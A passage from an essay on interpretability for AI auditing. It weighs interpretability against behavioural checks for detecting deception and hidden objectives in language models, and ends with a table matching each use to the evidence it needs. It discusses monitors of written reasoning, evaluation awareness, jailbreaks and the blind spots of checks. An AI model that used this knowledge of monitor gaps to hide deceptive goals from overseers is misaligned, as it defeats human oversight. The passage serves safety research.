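One reader replied that people who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception in it. The idea is attractive because it changes the implementation instead of trying to verify it. Another commenter answered that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model that it addresses. A part that seems understood may also carry information missing from its description. For example, a sparse autoencoder's features have exact strengths as well as labels, and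 the strengths could hold information that the labels leave out.

Combining checks helps most when they miss different models. If two checks each miss 20 per cent of harmful models and their misses are unrelated, 4 per cent get past both. If both checks miss the same models, 20 per cent still get through. Nanda values interpretability partly because its errors may be unrelated to those of behavioural tests. Other checks he considers promising include having a second model read the first one's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so that the first model concludes it is not being tested, and comparing the answers of copies that can't coordinate.

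Looking inside a model might give assurance that no list of tests can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions, only by encountering it in practice. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Such a guarantee would cover every input and so meet the worst-case standard. But this is a hope for future tools, and existing guarantees fall far short of that standard.

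Probably the strongest argument for relying more on internals now comes from a commenter on Nanda's post. Companies work hard to make a commercial model's answers sound friendly and honest, but they put far less direct pressure on its activations. Researchers who build models with hidden objectives for experiments don't polish the outputs nearly as much. Behavioural methods may therefore look better in those experiments than they would on a commercial model, whose internals could be better evidence than its answers. Nanda agrees in principle and replies that he chose his behavioural ideas to work despite this pressure.

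The argument is plausible and would explain why *AuditBench* favoured behavioural tools, but no one has tested it on the models it concerns. It would also be weaker if developers trained models against their interpretability tools, because training would then put pressure on the activations as well.

The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more sceptical than Nanda. It argues that for almost any practical aim, especially countering deception, a method that doesn't involve interpretability would probably work better. The warnings about Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 count against the strongest form of this claim, because reading the transcripts alone would not have produced them.

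Nanda's team has since moved somewhat closer to the sceptics' view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he describes giving up the goal of fully understanding models and focusing instead on tasks where researchers can check whether a tool helps. He cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than complex methods.

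### Matching the evidence to the use

How much an interpretation has to establish depends on its intended use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish several claims that researchers often treat as one, though each needs its own evidence: that a model contains some information, that it uses the information, that a particular component has a particular job, and that the components work together in a particular way.

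Research on zebra finches illustrates how a component can matter to a behavior without having a particular job in it. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The immediate effect came partly from the shock to other regions, so it did not show what the silenced region does. Ablations of neural networks have the same weakness, because removing one part can disrupt the others.

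Someone fixing a known fault often doesn't need to know exactly what a component does, as long as the fix works. A monitor can use information that the model contains but may not use, as long as that information reliably accompanies the behaviour. The worst-case standard applies in full only when ruling out hidden behaviour, because that requires a claim about everything the model might do.

| Use | What has to be true | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
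|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a known fault | Changing the identified part removes the fault | The change works on fresh inputs that show the fault and causes no new errors on a broad test set | The same fault may have another cause on other inputs |
| Monitoring a model in use | The signal accompanies the bad behaviour often enough to be useful | Measured rates of misses and false alarms on realistic inputs, including kinds of failure that nobody used to build the monitor; a comparison with reading the transcript alone | Failures that don't produce the signal, and changes after further training |
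| Ruling out hidden behaviour | No compatible implementation does serious harm on any input the model may receive | A proof that covers the whole range of inputs. Without one, only a lower probability is possible, from evidence about training, blind audits with known miss rates, checks that fail in different ways, and limits on what the model can do | Without a proof, any behaviour unlike those the auditors practised on |
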